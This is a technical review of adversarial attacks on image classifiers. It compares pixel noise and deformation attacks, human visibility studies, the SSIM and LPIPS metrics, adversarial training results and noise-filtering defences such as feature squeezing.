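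This is a hard test because the target model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel noise of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling it may take more obtrusive changes than fooling an ordinary model. DiffAttack did better in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), in which eight people saw one picture at a time and said whether it was original or modified. They judged 57% of DiffAttack's pictures to be original, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures and 11.5% and 19.2% for two pixel-level attacks. Different target models may explain part of the contrast with SCOOTER, but with eight participants the figures are only a rough guide.

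None of these recent studies tested a pure deformation attack. AdvPP comes closest, since it deforms parts of the background, but it also sharpens edges. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the stAdv study. They show, however, that an attack can be obvious even if it adds no noise. Natural Color Fool, for example, often covers the whole picture in unrealistic colours.

### SSIM and LPIPS as substitutes for viewers

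Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a formula instead. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing a single attack at about £215.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures x and y window by window. As given by Sen and colleagues, it is the product of three factors:

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}$$

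Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ is the standard deviation, which measures contrast, and σ_xy is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns vary together. The constants C keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical windows score 1.

SSIM partly accounts for masking. Suppose an attacker raises half the pixels in a window by 2/255 and lowers the other half by 2/255, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. With the usual constants (C₂ = 0.0009, and C₃ half of that), SSIM falls by about 0.064 in a perfectly flat window, but by only 0.003 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1.

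But it handles movement badly. If the striped row (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) moves by one pixel, the average and the contrast stay the same, but bright pixels now line up with dark ones in the original. The last factor drops to about −0.99, close to the worst possible score, although a person would see the same stripes. Kellnhofer, Ritschel and colleagues (2016) criticise existing methods for this reason in *Transformation-aware perceptual image metric*. People can see that a rotated copy shows the same picture, and the formulas don't compensate for the rotation as the visual system does.

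LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what the two pictures do inside a neural network trained to recognise objects:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(a^l_{hw}(x) - a^l_{hw}(y)\right) \right\|_2^2$$

LPIPS compares two images by passing both through a neural network. Each layer produces a grid with a list of activations, scaled to length one, at each position. LPIPS subtracts one image's lists from the other's, multiplies the differences by a set of weights, squares them, averages over the grid, and adds up the layers. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. The deeper layers respond to larger areas of the picture, so a small shift usually affects LPIPS less than it affects a pixel-by-pixel distance.

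Adversarial attacks are designed to disturb neural networks, so distances computed with a network can misrepresent what people see. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler distance of this kind, based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3. Changes to the macaw that people could just notice had very different median distances, 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise, which the researchers had computed against that same network. The problem may be smaller for LPIPS, which uses several layers and fitted weights, and often a different network from the one under attack. But noise that fools one network often disturbs others too. An attacker can also search for images with a low LPIPS distance, and might find some that people can easily tell apart from the original.

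*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) notes that researchers usually test image quality metrics on digital distortions, which leave out natural changes such as shifts, rotations and scaling. A metric can therefore match people's judgments of noise and compression but still misjudge a deformation. This makes the low LPIPS distances reported for deformation attacks weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

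Fazlija and colleagues found that automatic scores matched their human ratings poorly. People found Natural Color Fool the most obvious of the six attacks, yet it came first in an overall ranking based on eight automatic measures. Of the 15 measures they tested that compare each altered picture with its original, TOPIQ did best, but its correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks.

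GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also judged the pictures, with nearly the same instructions as the human participants. It rated 96% of the real pictures as real and 89% to 95% of the recoloured ones as modified, but it rated only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as modified. Newer models may do better, but this result shows that a model used in place of human participants can match them on obvious changes and fail on subtle ones.

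## How strength trades against visibility

An attacker who wants more errors can use a larger budget, but people are more likely to notice the change. Noise becomes grainier, and a deformed picture starts to look bent or jagged.

### What each budget buys

Let g be the gradient of the loss at one pixel of a grey picture. An attacker who may change that pixel by up to ε grey levels can raise the loss by about ε|g|. An attacker who may move the content there by up to τ pixels can raise it by about

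$$\tau \, |g| \, |\nabla x|$$

where |∇x| is the picture's slope. The two gains are equal where the slope is ε/τ. If the noise budget is 2 grey levels and content may move half a pixel, that is 4 levels per pixel. Noise does more damage in flatter areas. At an edge with a slope of 80 levels per pixel, the displacement changes the value by 40 levels, twenty times the noise budget.

Noise can change a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, while a displacement moves all three channels together. Suppose the gradients of the loss for the three channels are (2, −1, −1) and the pixel lies on an edge between dark and light grey, where every channel has the same slope. The effects of a displacement on the loss then cancel out, but a pixel-level attacker can raise the loss by 4ε by brightening red and darkening green and blue, each by ε. Where the three channels share an edge, only movement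 across it changes the pixel's colour, so the deformation attacker controls one useful number per pixel, compared with three for the pixel-level attacker.

A deformation attack is stronger when it may move content further or move neighbouring pixels more independently. ADef's success rate fell from 99% to 68% as a wider blur made its deformations smoother. In Alaifari and colleagues' histograms of the largest displacement in each image, most values for undefended models are well below the 3-pixel limit. The average for Inception v3 was 0.60 pixels, so at most half of the successful images can have needed 1.2 pixels or more. A limit of 1.2 pixels would therefore have left ADef with a success rate of at least 49%. The true figure is probably much higher, because the rate would be that low only if half the images needed no movement at all.

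How far an attack must move image content also depends on which wrong label it produces. ADef made the classifier label one handwritten 9 as a 4 by moving content at most 0.57 pixels, but had to move content up to 2.53 pixels to get the label 1.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that flow attacks mostly rearrange pixels locally where colours change sharply, however much weight the attacker gives to smoothness, so strong flows don't necessarily look like smooth bending.

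### Seven attacks under one procedure

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compares the visibility and strength of seven attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Each attack has three budgets, each twice the one before.

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original photograph and its altered version in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. They also included pairs of identical pictures, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

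In each table cell, the first number is the share of altered pairs that people called different. The second is the attack's strength, which is the error rate of a model trained against that same attack.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
| L2 noise | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| JPEG (changes frequencies) | 6% / 19.5% | 16% / 25.2% | 51% / 44.0% |
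| stAdv (moves content) | 8% / 28.1% | 17% / 34.7% | 37% / 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv (changes colours) | 14% / 14.8% | 42% / 30.8% | 75% / 71.1% |
| PPGD (limits LPIPS) | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA (limits LPIPS) | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100.0% |

Among the first five attacks, L2 noise was the strongest for its visibility. At the large budget, people noticed stAdv 37% of the time, and its strength was 55.4%. Linear interpolation between the medium and large budgets for L2 noise gives a strength of about 78% at the same visibility. L-infinity noise was almost equal to stAdv at the large budget, but stronger and harder to notice at the medium budget. These results contradict the common view that noise is easier to notice than deformation.

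The strength figures include pictures that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Laidlaw and colleagues report accuracies that can be used to correct for this at the medium budget. Among pictures that the model first labelled correctly, the success rate is about 46% for L2 noise, 32% for L-infinity noise and 15% for stAdv, so the correction widens the lead of noise over stAdv.

A more serious complication is that each attack was tested on a different model, trained to resist that attack. The low figure for stAdv may mean that training works unusually well against deformations, rather than that deformations are weak. Results on ordinary models don't settle the question, because both kinds of noise and stAdv reduced accuracy to 0.0% at the medium budget. An attacker facing an ordinary model can therefore use either noise or deformation at a level that few people notice.

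The procedure may also have affected the ranking. The blank screen probably made deformations harder to notice by hiding the jump in content, yet noise still did well. However, participants always saw the original, and they might have missed more of the deformations without it.

### Can LPIPS stand in for people?

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the viewers' answers with LPIPS, the neural-network distance. They averaged the LPIPS distance for each attack at each budget and found a correlation of 0.94 between these averages and how often people noticed the attack. They computed this LPIPS distance with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

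The 0.94 correlation comes from averages over many pictures, which hide the differences between individual pictures. Larger budgets also increase both the distance and the visibility of every attack, which raises the correlation. This may explain why the SCOOTER study found much weaker correlations, with even the best automatic measure rarely above 0.3 against human ratings. LPIPS may therefore predict how visible an attack is on average but still be a poor guide to a single picture.

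The last two attacks in the table search for the most damaging change within an LPIPS limit. Both change pixel values directly, so they are pixel-level attacks, but neither has an Lp budget. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) maximises

$$\max_{i \neq \ell} \left(Z(y)_i - Z(y)_\ell\right) - \lambda \max\left(0, d(x, y) - \epsilon\right)$$

The first term is the amount by which the highest logit among the wrong labels exceeds that of the correct label ℓ. The second is a penalty that applies only when the LPIPS distance d from the original exceeds the limit ε. The attacker starts with a small λ and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is over the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still over the limit after that, a final step brings it back within ε.

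Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) works more like PGD. It approximates the effect of a small pixel change r on the LPIPS activations by a matrix J, so that the LPIPS distance is about the length of Jr. The best step within a fixed LPIPS distance then points in the direction

$$(J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla_x L$$

where L is the amount that the attacker wants to increase. Suppose that one pixel has a gradient of 2 and shifts the activations by 1 per unit of change, while another has a gradient of 1 and shifts them by 0.25. If their effects on the activations don't overlap, the step changes them in proportion to 2/1² and 1/0.25², or 2 and 16. The second pixel affects the classifier half as much but changes eight times as far, because LPIPS barely registers it. An Lp budget ignores that difference.

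PPGD and LPA were both stronger relative to their visibility than L2 noise was. With the medium budget, PPGD had a strength of 68.6% and people noticed it 9% of the time. LPA had the same LPIPS limit, but people noticed it 27% of the time. PPGD may have used less of the allowed distance, but an equal LPIPS limit still doesn't guarantee equal visibility.

### What training against one attack does to the other

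Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each trained model against attacks that it had not seen in training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity noise and 1 for L2 noise:

| Training images | No attack | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
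| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| LPIPS-limited attacks | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

Models trained against L-infinity noise were 4.8% accurate under stAdv, and models trained against stAdv were 0.1% accurate under L-infinity noise. Doubling the stAdv budget during training raised accuracy under stAdv to 76.1%, but accuracy under L-infinity noise was still 0.2%.

The separation was less complete on ImageNet-100. A model trained on L2 noise kept 22.8% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 4.6% for one trained on L-infinity noise.

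Training on LPIPS-limited attacks worked against both pixel-level and deformation-based attacks, although the model never saw stAdv images. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances, but not similar Lp distances, so one moderate LPIPS limit covers them all. On ImageNet-100, the LPIPS-trained model resisted all five other attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained on a single attack. LPA still reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

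### Why the published results disagree

Other papers report much lower success rates for deformations against models trained on noise. Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv, a deformation attack, on models with three kinds of adversarial training, and it succeeded on 28% to 50% of images. Two pixel-level attacks, FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, succeeded on 1% to 23%.

The experiment's description suggests that the researchers made these images against the undefended models and then showed them to the defended ones. The results support this. Against two CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD, the Carlini and Wagner images succeeded only 21.4% and 13.9% of the time. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, noise made directly against such a model, with the same budget of 8/255, fooled it on about 44% of correctly labelled images. The stAdv results therefore seem to measure how well the images transfer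 to another model, and a white-box attack would probably have succeeded more often.

In *Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), one hardened model was 90.4% accurate on images warped to fool an undefended model, and 68.0% accurate on images warped to fool the hardened model itself.

Their attack also has an explicit limit on how far pixels can move, which stAdv lacks. Each step changes every displacement by a fixed length in the most damaging direction, then shortens any displacement that exceeds the limit. For CIFAR-10, they set this limit to 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the image's width. A model trained against PGD kept 45.6% accuracy under this attack, compared with the 4.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues found with stAdv.

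| Test | Noise-trained model | How the attacker made the images | Success on correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | against an undefended model, no limit on distance | 32% and 49%, as reported |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | against the model itself, stAdv's usual budget | about 94% |
| Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-10 | against the model itself, up to 0.3 pixels | about 47% |
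| Alaifari and colleagues | MNIST | against the model itself, up to 3 pixels | 6.67% and 20.35% |

The difference between the second and third rows probably comes mainly from the limit on how far content can move. By the first-order rule, moving content by 0.3 pixels changes a value by more than 8 grey levels only where the slope exceeds about 27 levels per pixel. Everywhere else, the change is within the noise budget used in training. If content can move a whole pixel, the threshold drops to 8 levels per pixel, and many more edges exceed it. Zhang and Wang also found that the model's accuracy fell as they raised the limit towards one pixel.

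ADef's low success rates on MNIST also fit this explanation. Alaifari and colleagues trained those models with a noise budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the models had learned to tolerate much larger changes at the edges of pen strokes. The attack method may also matter, since ADef uses a linear approximation and can fail where a more thorough search would succeed.

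Alaifari and colleagues report one result that reverses the CIFAR-10 pattern. Training the digit classifiers on ADef images protected them less than training on PGD noise did, and ADef still succeeded on 54% and 45% of digits. PGD noise fooled the ADef-trained models every time. The researchers consider the comparison inconclusive until someone repeats it on ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues resolve another part of the disagreement by separating local flows from movements of the whole picture. They allowed the second kind of attack to shift, rotate, stretch and shear the image. The table shows the average accuracy over several attack strengths, counting only images that each model labelled correctly without an attack:

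| Images and training | Noise | Local flow | Whole-picture movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 photographs, ordinary | 4.7% | 34.6% | 49.7% |
| Caltech-256 photographs, PGD | 82.4% | 88.0% | 21.7% |

Training against noise made the models much more resistant to local flows but more vulnerable to movements of the whole picture. Sun and colleagues explain this with maps of each pixel's influence, which suggest that PGD-trained models concentrate on object outlines, while models trained on whole-picture movements use pixels spread more evenly over the image.

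The slope rule offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. A small flow produces changes similar in size to the training noise. A 10-degree rotation moves a point that is 15 pixels from the centre by about 2.6 pixels, which produces changes far larger than the noise. This explains why noise training wouldn't help against rotations but not why it does harm, so the explanation based on outlines may still be needed.

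These tests of deformations against hardened models date from 2018 to 2021, and newer hardened models may behave differently.

### Noise and warping together

An attacker can also use both kinds of change at once. Zhang and Wang write the combined image as

$$y(u) = x(u + t(u)) + r(u)$$

In each round, the attacker improves the flow t while keeping the noise r fixed, applies the new flow, and then improves the noise. This order lets the noise adapt to the latest deformation. With the usual noise budget of 8 and a flow of at most 0.3 pixels, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had these accuracies:

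| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.7% |
| Noise | 44.9% |
| Flow | 45.6% |
| Both | 11.6% |

If noise and flow fooled the model independently, it would still classify about 24% of images correctly when both were applied. The actual figure is less than half that, so the two changes reinforce each other, fooling the model on some images where neither would alone. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 22.6% under noise, 24.6% under flow and 4.8% under both.

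The combined attack can use the full budget for each kind of change, so people may notice it more easily than either attack alone. A fair test would reduce both budgets until the combined attack was no more visible than a single one. Zhang and Wang did not test visibility with viewers, so their results show that the combined attack is stronger but not whether it is harder to notice.

Training on combined attacks with several attack steps per image raised accuracy under the combined attack to 29.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 76.4%. Training with one step per image appeared to do much better, with 53.1% under the combined attack and 92.1% on ordinary pictures. That result calls for caution, because the one-step model's accuracy under noise fell from 64.0% to 52.7% when PGD took 100 steps instead of 20, so the 20-step attack had clearly not found the worst noise within the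 allowed limit.

### Fainter noise in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on pixel-level attacks has tried to reduce the noise without losing strength. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, borrow the step-by-step procedure of diffusion models but not the neural network that normally removes the noise. The attacker mixes the picture with random noise n:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_T}\, n$$

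The attacker knows the noise n, so subtracting it over many small steps would recover the original picture exactly. At each step, the attack changes n slightly in the direction that increases log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label. These changes add up to the final perturbation.

An attack that follows the gradient of log(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label, makes smaller changes at each step as p falls. With only two labels, the gradient with respect to the gap between their logits has size p, so it is 0.9 when the model is 90% sure of the correct label and 0.01 when it is 1% sure. A PGD attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it continues to take full steps after the model has changed its answer.

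On four ordinary ImageNet models, AdvAD succeeded on an average of 99.9% of images with an average L2 distance of 1.34. Against ResNet-50, the distance was 1.06, compared with 8.17 for PGD. Spread evenly over the picture, these are about 0.7 and 5.4 brightness levels per value. Reducing the maximum change had little effect at first:

| Largest change allowed | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
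|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99.7% | 1.06 |
| 4/255 | 98.6% | 0.93 |
| 2/255 | 96.1% | 0.82 |
| 1/255 | 87.4% | 0.66 |

PGD is a weak baseline for this purpose because it isn't designed to use less than its full budget. Carlini and Wagner reported an average distance of only 0.32 in 2016, although for a different model. AdvAD is therefore good evidence that nearly invisible noise can fool recent models, but weaker evidence that its diffusion procedure makes this possible.

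Fainter noise is less effective when the attacker doesn't have the target model. Li and colleagues made images against ResNet-50 and tested them on another classifier, MobileNetV2. With 1,000 small steps, the attack fooled MobileNetV2 18.3% of the time. With ten larger steps, the rate rose to 44.3%, but the L2 distance grew from 1.06 to 7.21. AdvAD was also less successful against hardened models, fooling a hardened Swin transformer on 60.2% of images and a hardened ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on 62.7%.

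Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that researchers often compare such attacks wrongly, by giving each one the same budget and comparing the resulting pictures. At a budget of 16/255, PGD's pictures look cleaner than those of OPS, an attack designed to transfer well, but PGD succeeds only 32% of the time and OPS 96%. These rates are averages over eight models, including the one the attacker used to make the images.

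Dai and colleagues instead varied the budget and compared attacks at equal success rates. OPS matched PGD's 32% success rate with a much smaller budget, and its images scored better than PGD's on the image quality measures. An attack that looks worse at a fixed budget can therefore be less visible when an attacker needs a certain success rate.

They also changed how attacks use their budget. Noise attacks tend to push many pixels to the maximum change, which produces coloured specks and rings around edges. Their method, ST, adds a penalty on the largest change:

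$$\min_r \; -J(x + r, \ell) + \lambda \|r\|_\infty$$

The attacker keeps a second list, with one correction for each pixel value, and subtracts it from every step. The method updates this list from the noise so far and limits the sum of its absolute values. The limit removes the smaller corrections first, so the list mainly restrains the pixels that have changed the most. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer pixels reach the full budget, though some still do.

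Across seven attacks with a budget of 16/255, ST lowered the LPIPS distance by an average of 17%, with a range of 7% to 31%, while success rates stayed about the same or rose slightly. Dai and colleagues used only automatic measures, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference. Most participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey recognised altered pictures at half this budget, so the noise may still be easy to see with ST.

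## What simple noise filters remove and what they leave

Simple noise filters apply fixed formulas, most of them taken from ordinary image processing. How much of an attack they undo depends on the pattern of the change to the image and on how far that change exceeds the minimum needed to produce a different label.

### Averages and medians

A 3 by 3 mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the nine pixels in the square centred on it. If an attacker adds a checkerboard of +8 and −8 grey levels to a flat area, each square contains five changes of one sign and four of the other. All but one cancel, so the average change is 8/9, or about 0.9. Random signs cancel less completely and leave a typical change of 8/√9, or about 2.7. The noise that Yin and colleagues measured on normally trained models is spread evenly across all frequencies, so a mean filter should also reduce it to about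 a third of its original size.

A deformation leaves a different kind of change. Take a row of pixels that crosses a vertical edge, with the values (50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200), and move the edge one pixel to the left:

| | Original row | Row with moved edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200 | 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 0, 150, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the mean filter | 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200 | 50, 100, 150, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 50, 50, 50, 0, 0 |

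The filter spreads the difference of 150 over three pixels but cancels none of it, because there is no opposite change nearby. Whether the classifier still makes the mistake depends on its gradient. Three differences of 50 affect its output as much as one of 150 if the gradient is about the same at all three pixels, and less if the gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel. A thin line is easier to repair than an edge, because a line one pixel wide that moves by one pixel leaves a difference of −150 right beside one of +150, and these partly cancel in the average.

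A median filter sorts the nine values in the square and replaces the centre pixel with the middle one. A single bright speck on a flat background is never the middle value, so the filter removes it completely. The filter does not change the checkerboard, because the centre and the four corners share the same value and make up five of the nine pixels. It also leaves straight edges in place, so it does not undo an attack that has moved one.

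### Five other filters

Bit-depth rounding reduces the number of brightness levels. With b bits, the program scales each value to a range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1, rounds it to a whole number and scales it back. Four bits leave 16 levels, 17 grey levels apart. If a pixel goes from 100 to 98, both values round to 102 and the change disappears. If it goes from 94 to 92, the first rounds to 102 and the second to 85, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 17. If a photograph's values are spread evenly between the permitted levels, a change of 2 crosses a rounding point about 2 times in 17. The average change therefore stays at about 2 but is concentrated in fewer pixels.

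The table compares three filters. Each entry is the difference between the filtered altered picture and the filtered original, in grey levels.

| Change | 3 by 3 mean | 3 by 3 median | 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of ±8 on a grey of 100 | ±0.9 | ±8 | 0 and −17 |
| One pixel raised from 100 to 200 | 11 at nine pixels | none | 102 at one pixel |
| Edge between 50 and 200 moved one pixel | 50 across three pixels | 150 across one pixel | 153 across one pixel |

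Non-local means also averages, but for each small patch it searches a larger area for patches that look similar and averages those. If it finds 16 patches that differ only in independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to a quarter. Edges stay sharp because the filter averages them with similar edges.

Total-variation smoothing looks for a new picture z that stays close to the incoming picture y but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels i and j:

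$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - y\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \sim j} |z_i - z_j|$$

In a flat row, a single pixel that is 8 levels too bright adds 16 to the sum of absolute differences between neighboring pixels, and the filter can lower the sum by removing the excess brightness. A step from 50 to 200 adds 150 wherever it is, so moving a displaced edge back would not lower the sum.

Wavelet denoising splits a picture into local averages and deviations from them, then sets the small deviations to zero. Suppose it removes every deviation below 10. The pixel pair (108, 92) deviates from its average of 100 by 8, so it becomes (100, 100). The pair (50, 200) deviates from its average of 125 by 75, so it doesn't change.

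JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are usually larger for finer waves. With a step of 40, a strength of 15 rounds to 0, which removes the wave, and a strength of 130 rounds to 120.

None of these filters looks for displaced content. They undo a deformation only if they happen to weaken its effect on the classifier.

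### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested rounding, medians and non-local means against up to eleven pixel-level attacks. They attacked 100 correctly classified images from each of three collections, with full access to the classifier but without taking the filters into account. The table gives the average accuracy on attacked images and the accuracy on ordinary ones:

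| Images | Filter | Attacked | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 13.0% | 99.4% |
| | 1-bit rounding | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| | 3 by 3 median | 55.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| | 4-bit rounding | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| | 2 by 2 median | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| | non-local means | 53.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | none | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| | 4-bit rounding | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| | 2 by 2 median | 68.1% | 65.4% |
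| | 3 by 3 median | 67.2% | 62.1% |
| | non-local means | 57.1% | 65.4% |

Rounding each pixel to a single bit works on MNIST because the digits are almost purely black and white. A pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can change by 0.3 without crossing the cutoff at 0.5. This filter raised accuracy on images from Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed at 0% on images from their L0 attack, which turns a few pixels from black to white or the reverse. The 3 by 3 median filter raised accuracy on those images to between 59% and 67%.

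The filters cause more additional errors on photographs. The 2 by 2 median filter gave the best average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures but caused about one additional error for every 18 unattacked pictures. If attacks are rare, those errors could easily outnumber the attacks that the filter undoes.

### Stronger noise can be harder to remove

The ImageNet results can be used to test whether more noticeable noise is easier to remove. The basic iterative method (BIM) in this table is PGD without the random start. Ranges cover two choices of target label.

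| Attack | Average L2 distance | 4-bit rounding | 3 by 3 median | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.01 | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| BIM | 1.41 | 4% | 41% | 25% |
| DeepFool | 0.73 | 44% | 66% | 57% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 1.31–1.91 | 66–79% | 73–76% | 77–82% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.67–1.03 | 82–84% | 77–79% | 86–87% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 6.83–9.08 | 38–67% | 79–81% | 43–47% |

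With the 3 by 3 median filter, accuracy was 33% on FGSM images but 77–79% on the much fainter images from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The L2 result is close to the best possible, since the filter kept at most 89% of the correct labels on ordinary pictures. The filter did just as well on the L0 images, where specks cover less than 1% of the picture but change by about 90% of the full brightness range.

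The size of the change therefore doesn't determine how well a filter works. BIM's noise was fainter than that of the L-infinity attack aimed at the least likely label, with an L2 distance of 1.41 compared with 1.91 and a largest change of 0.004 compared with 0.010. But the median filter gave only 41% accuracy on BIM images, compared with 76% on images from the other attack.

How well a filter works depends on the structure of the noise. Every column of the last row uses the same pictures and the same speck attack, but accuracy was about 80% with the median filter and about 45% with non-local means, which, unlike the median, doesn't suit isolated specks.

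Structure cannot explain everything, however. FGSM and the L2 attack both leave faint grain, yet rounding gave 5% accuracy on one and more than 80% on the other. The likely reason is how far each attack goes past the border between labels. Suppose an attacker has to shift the scores by m to change the label and actually shifts them by s. If a filter preserves a share k of that shift and hardly affects the picture otherwise, the attack survives as long as

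$$k\,s > m$$

An attack that moves an image just past the decision boundary fails if the filter removes even a tenth of its effect, while an attack with five times the necessary shift still works until the filter has removed four fifths. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) similarly argue in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* that changing as little as possible is part of what makes Carlini/Wagner attacks so effective, but also makes them easy to filter out.

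The rounding results for specks fit this explanation. Rounding leaves a speck almost intact, yet accuracy on the rounded L0 images was 38–67%. Rounding probably changed the rest of the picture just enough to return borderline images to the correct label.

The classifier's confidence in the wrong label is a poor measure of this distance. It averaged 99.7% for BIM, as expected, but only 64% for FGSM, less than the 76% for the L2 attack. FGSM only lowers the probability of the correct label, so several wrong labels may share the remaining probability while the correct label has far less. Xu and colleagues don't report how far the correct label's probability fell, so this explanation is a guess.

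Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested the explanation more directly with an ideal filter. They knew the exact noise in each attacked ImageNet picture, so they could erase part of it without changing the picture underneath. At a budget of 8 grey levels, erasing a random 80% of the FGSM noise raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. By the linear approximation, the remaining fifth should do about as much damage as FGSM noise of 1.6 levels over the whole picture. In a separate test with the same classifier, unfiltered FGSM noise of 1 and 2 levels gave accuracies of 16.4% and 11%, so 17% is close to the expected accuracy. At a budget of 1 level, erasing 80% of the noise raised accuracy to about 50%, compared with 79% on ordinary pictures.

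They also used wavelets to split PGD noise into a coarse part and fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. At a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 2% when they erased only the coarse part and 0% when they erased any one kind of detail. It reached 70% only when they erased everything except the diagonal detail. A checkerboard, the pattern a mean filter removes best, consists entirely of diagonal detail, so the noise that the filter removes best did little harm on its own.

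Real filters also did worse as the noise became stronger. This table gives accuracy under PGD for each budget in grey levels:

| Defence | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.9% | 51.1% | 35.3% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Wavelet denoising with super-resolution | 74.2% | 43.8% | 27.6% | 14.9% | 7.1% |

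Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. Super-resolution uses a neural network to add detail, so the last method is only partly a fixed filter.

Redgrave and Czajka found that people notice noise more often as it gets stronger. JPEG compression undoes most attacks when the noise strength is 1 level, but far fewer when it is 8 levels. So for a given kind of dense noise, attacks that are easier for people to notice are harder to filter out.

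### Comparing the answers before and after filtering

Xu and colleagues don't recommend relying on a filter alone, because it gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit. With 1-bit rounding, for example, a picture whose values are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey, but the filter turns it into a pattern of pure black and white. They recommend using filters in a detector instead. The program classifies the picture before and after filtering and adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

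$$\text{score} = \sum_i |p_i(x) - p_i(\text{filtered } x)|$$

If the classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% before filtering, and 20% and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The detector runs several filters, takes the highest score, and flags the picture if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary pictures exceeded it. They didn't need attacked pictures to set the threshold, but they did use them to compare combinations of filters by how many attacks each caught.

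| Images | Filters | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means | 86% | 8.3% |

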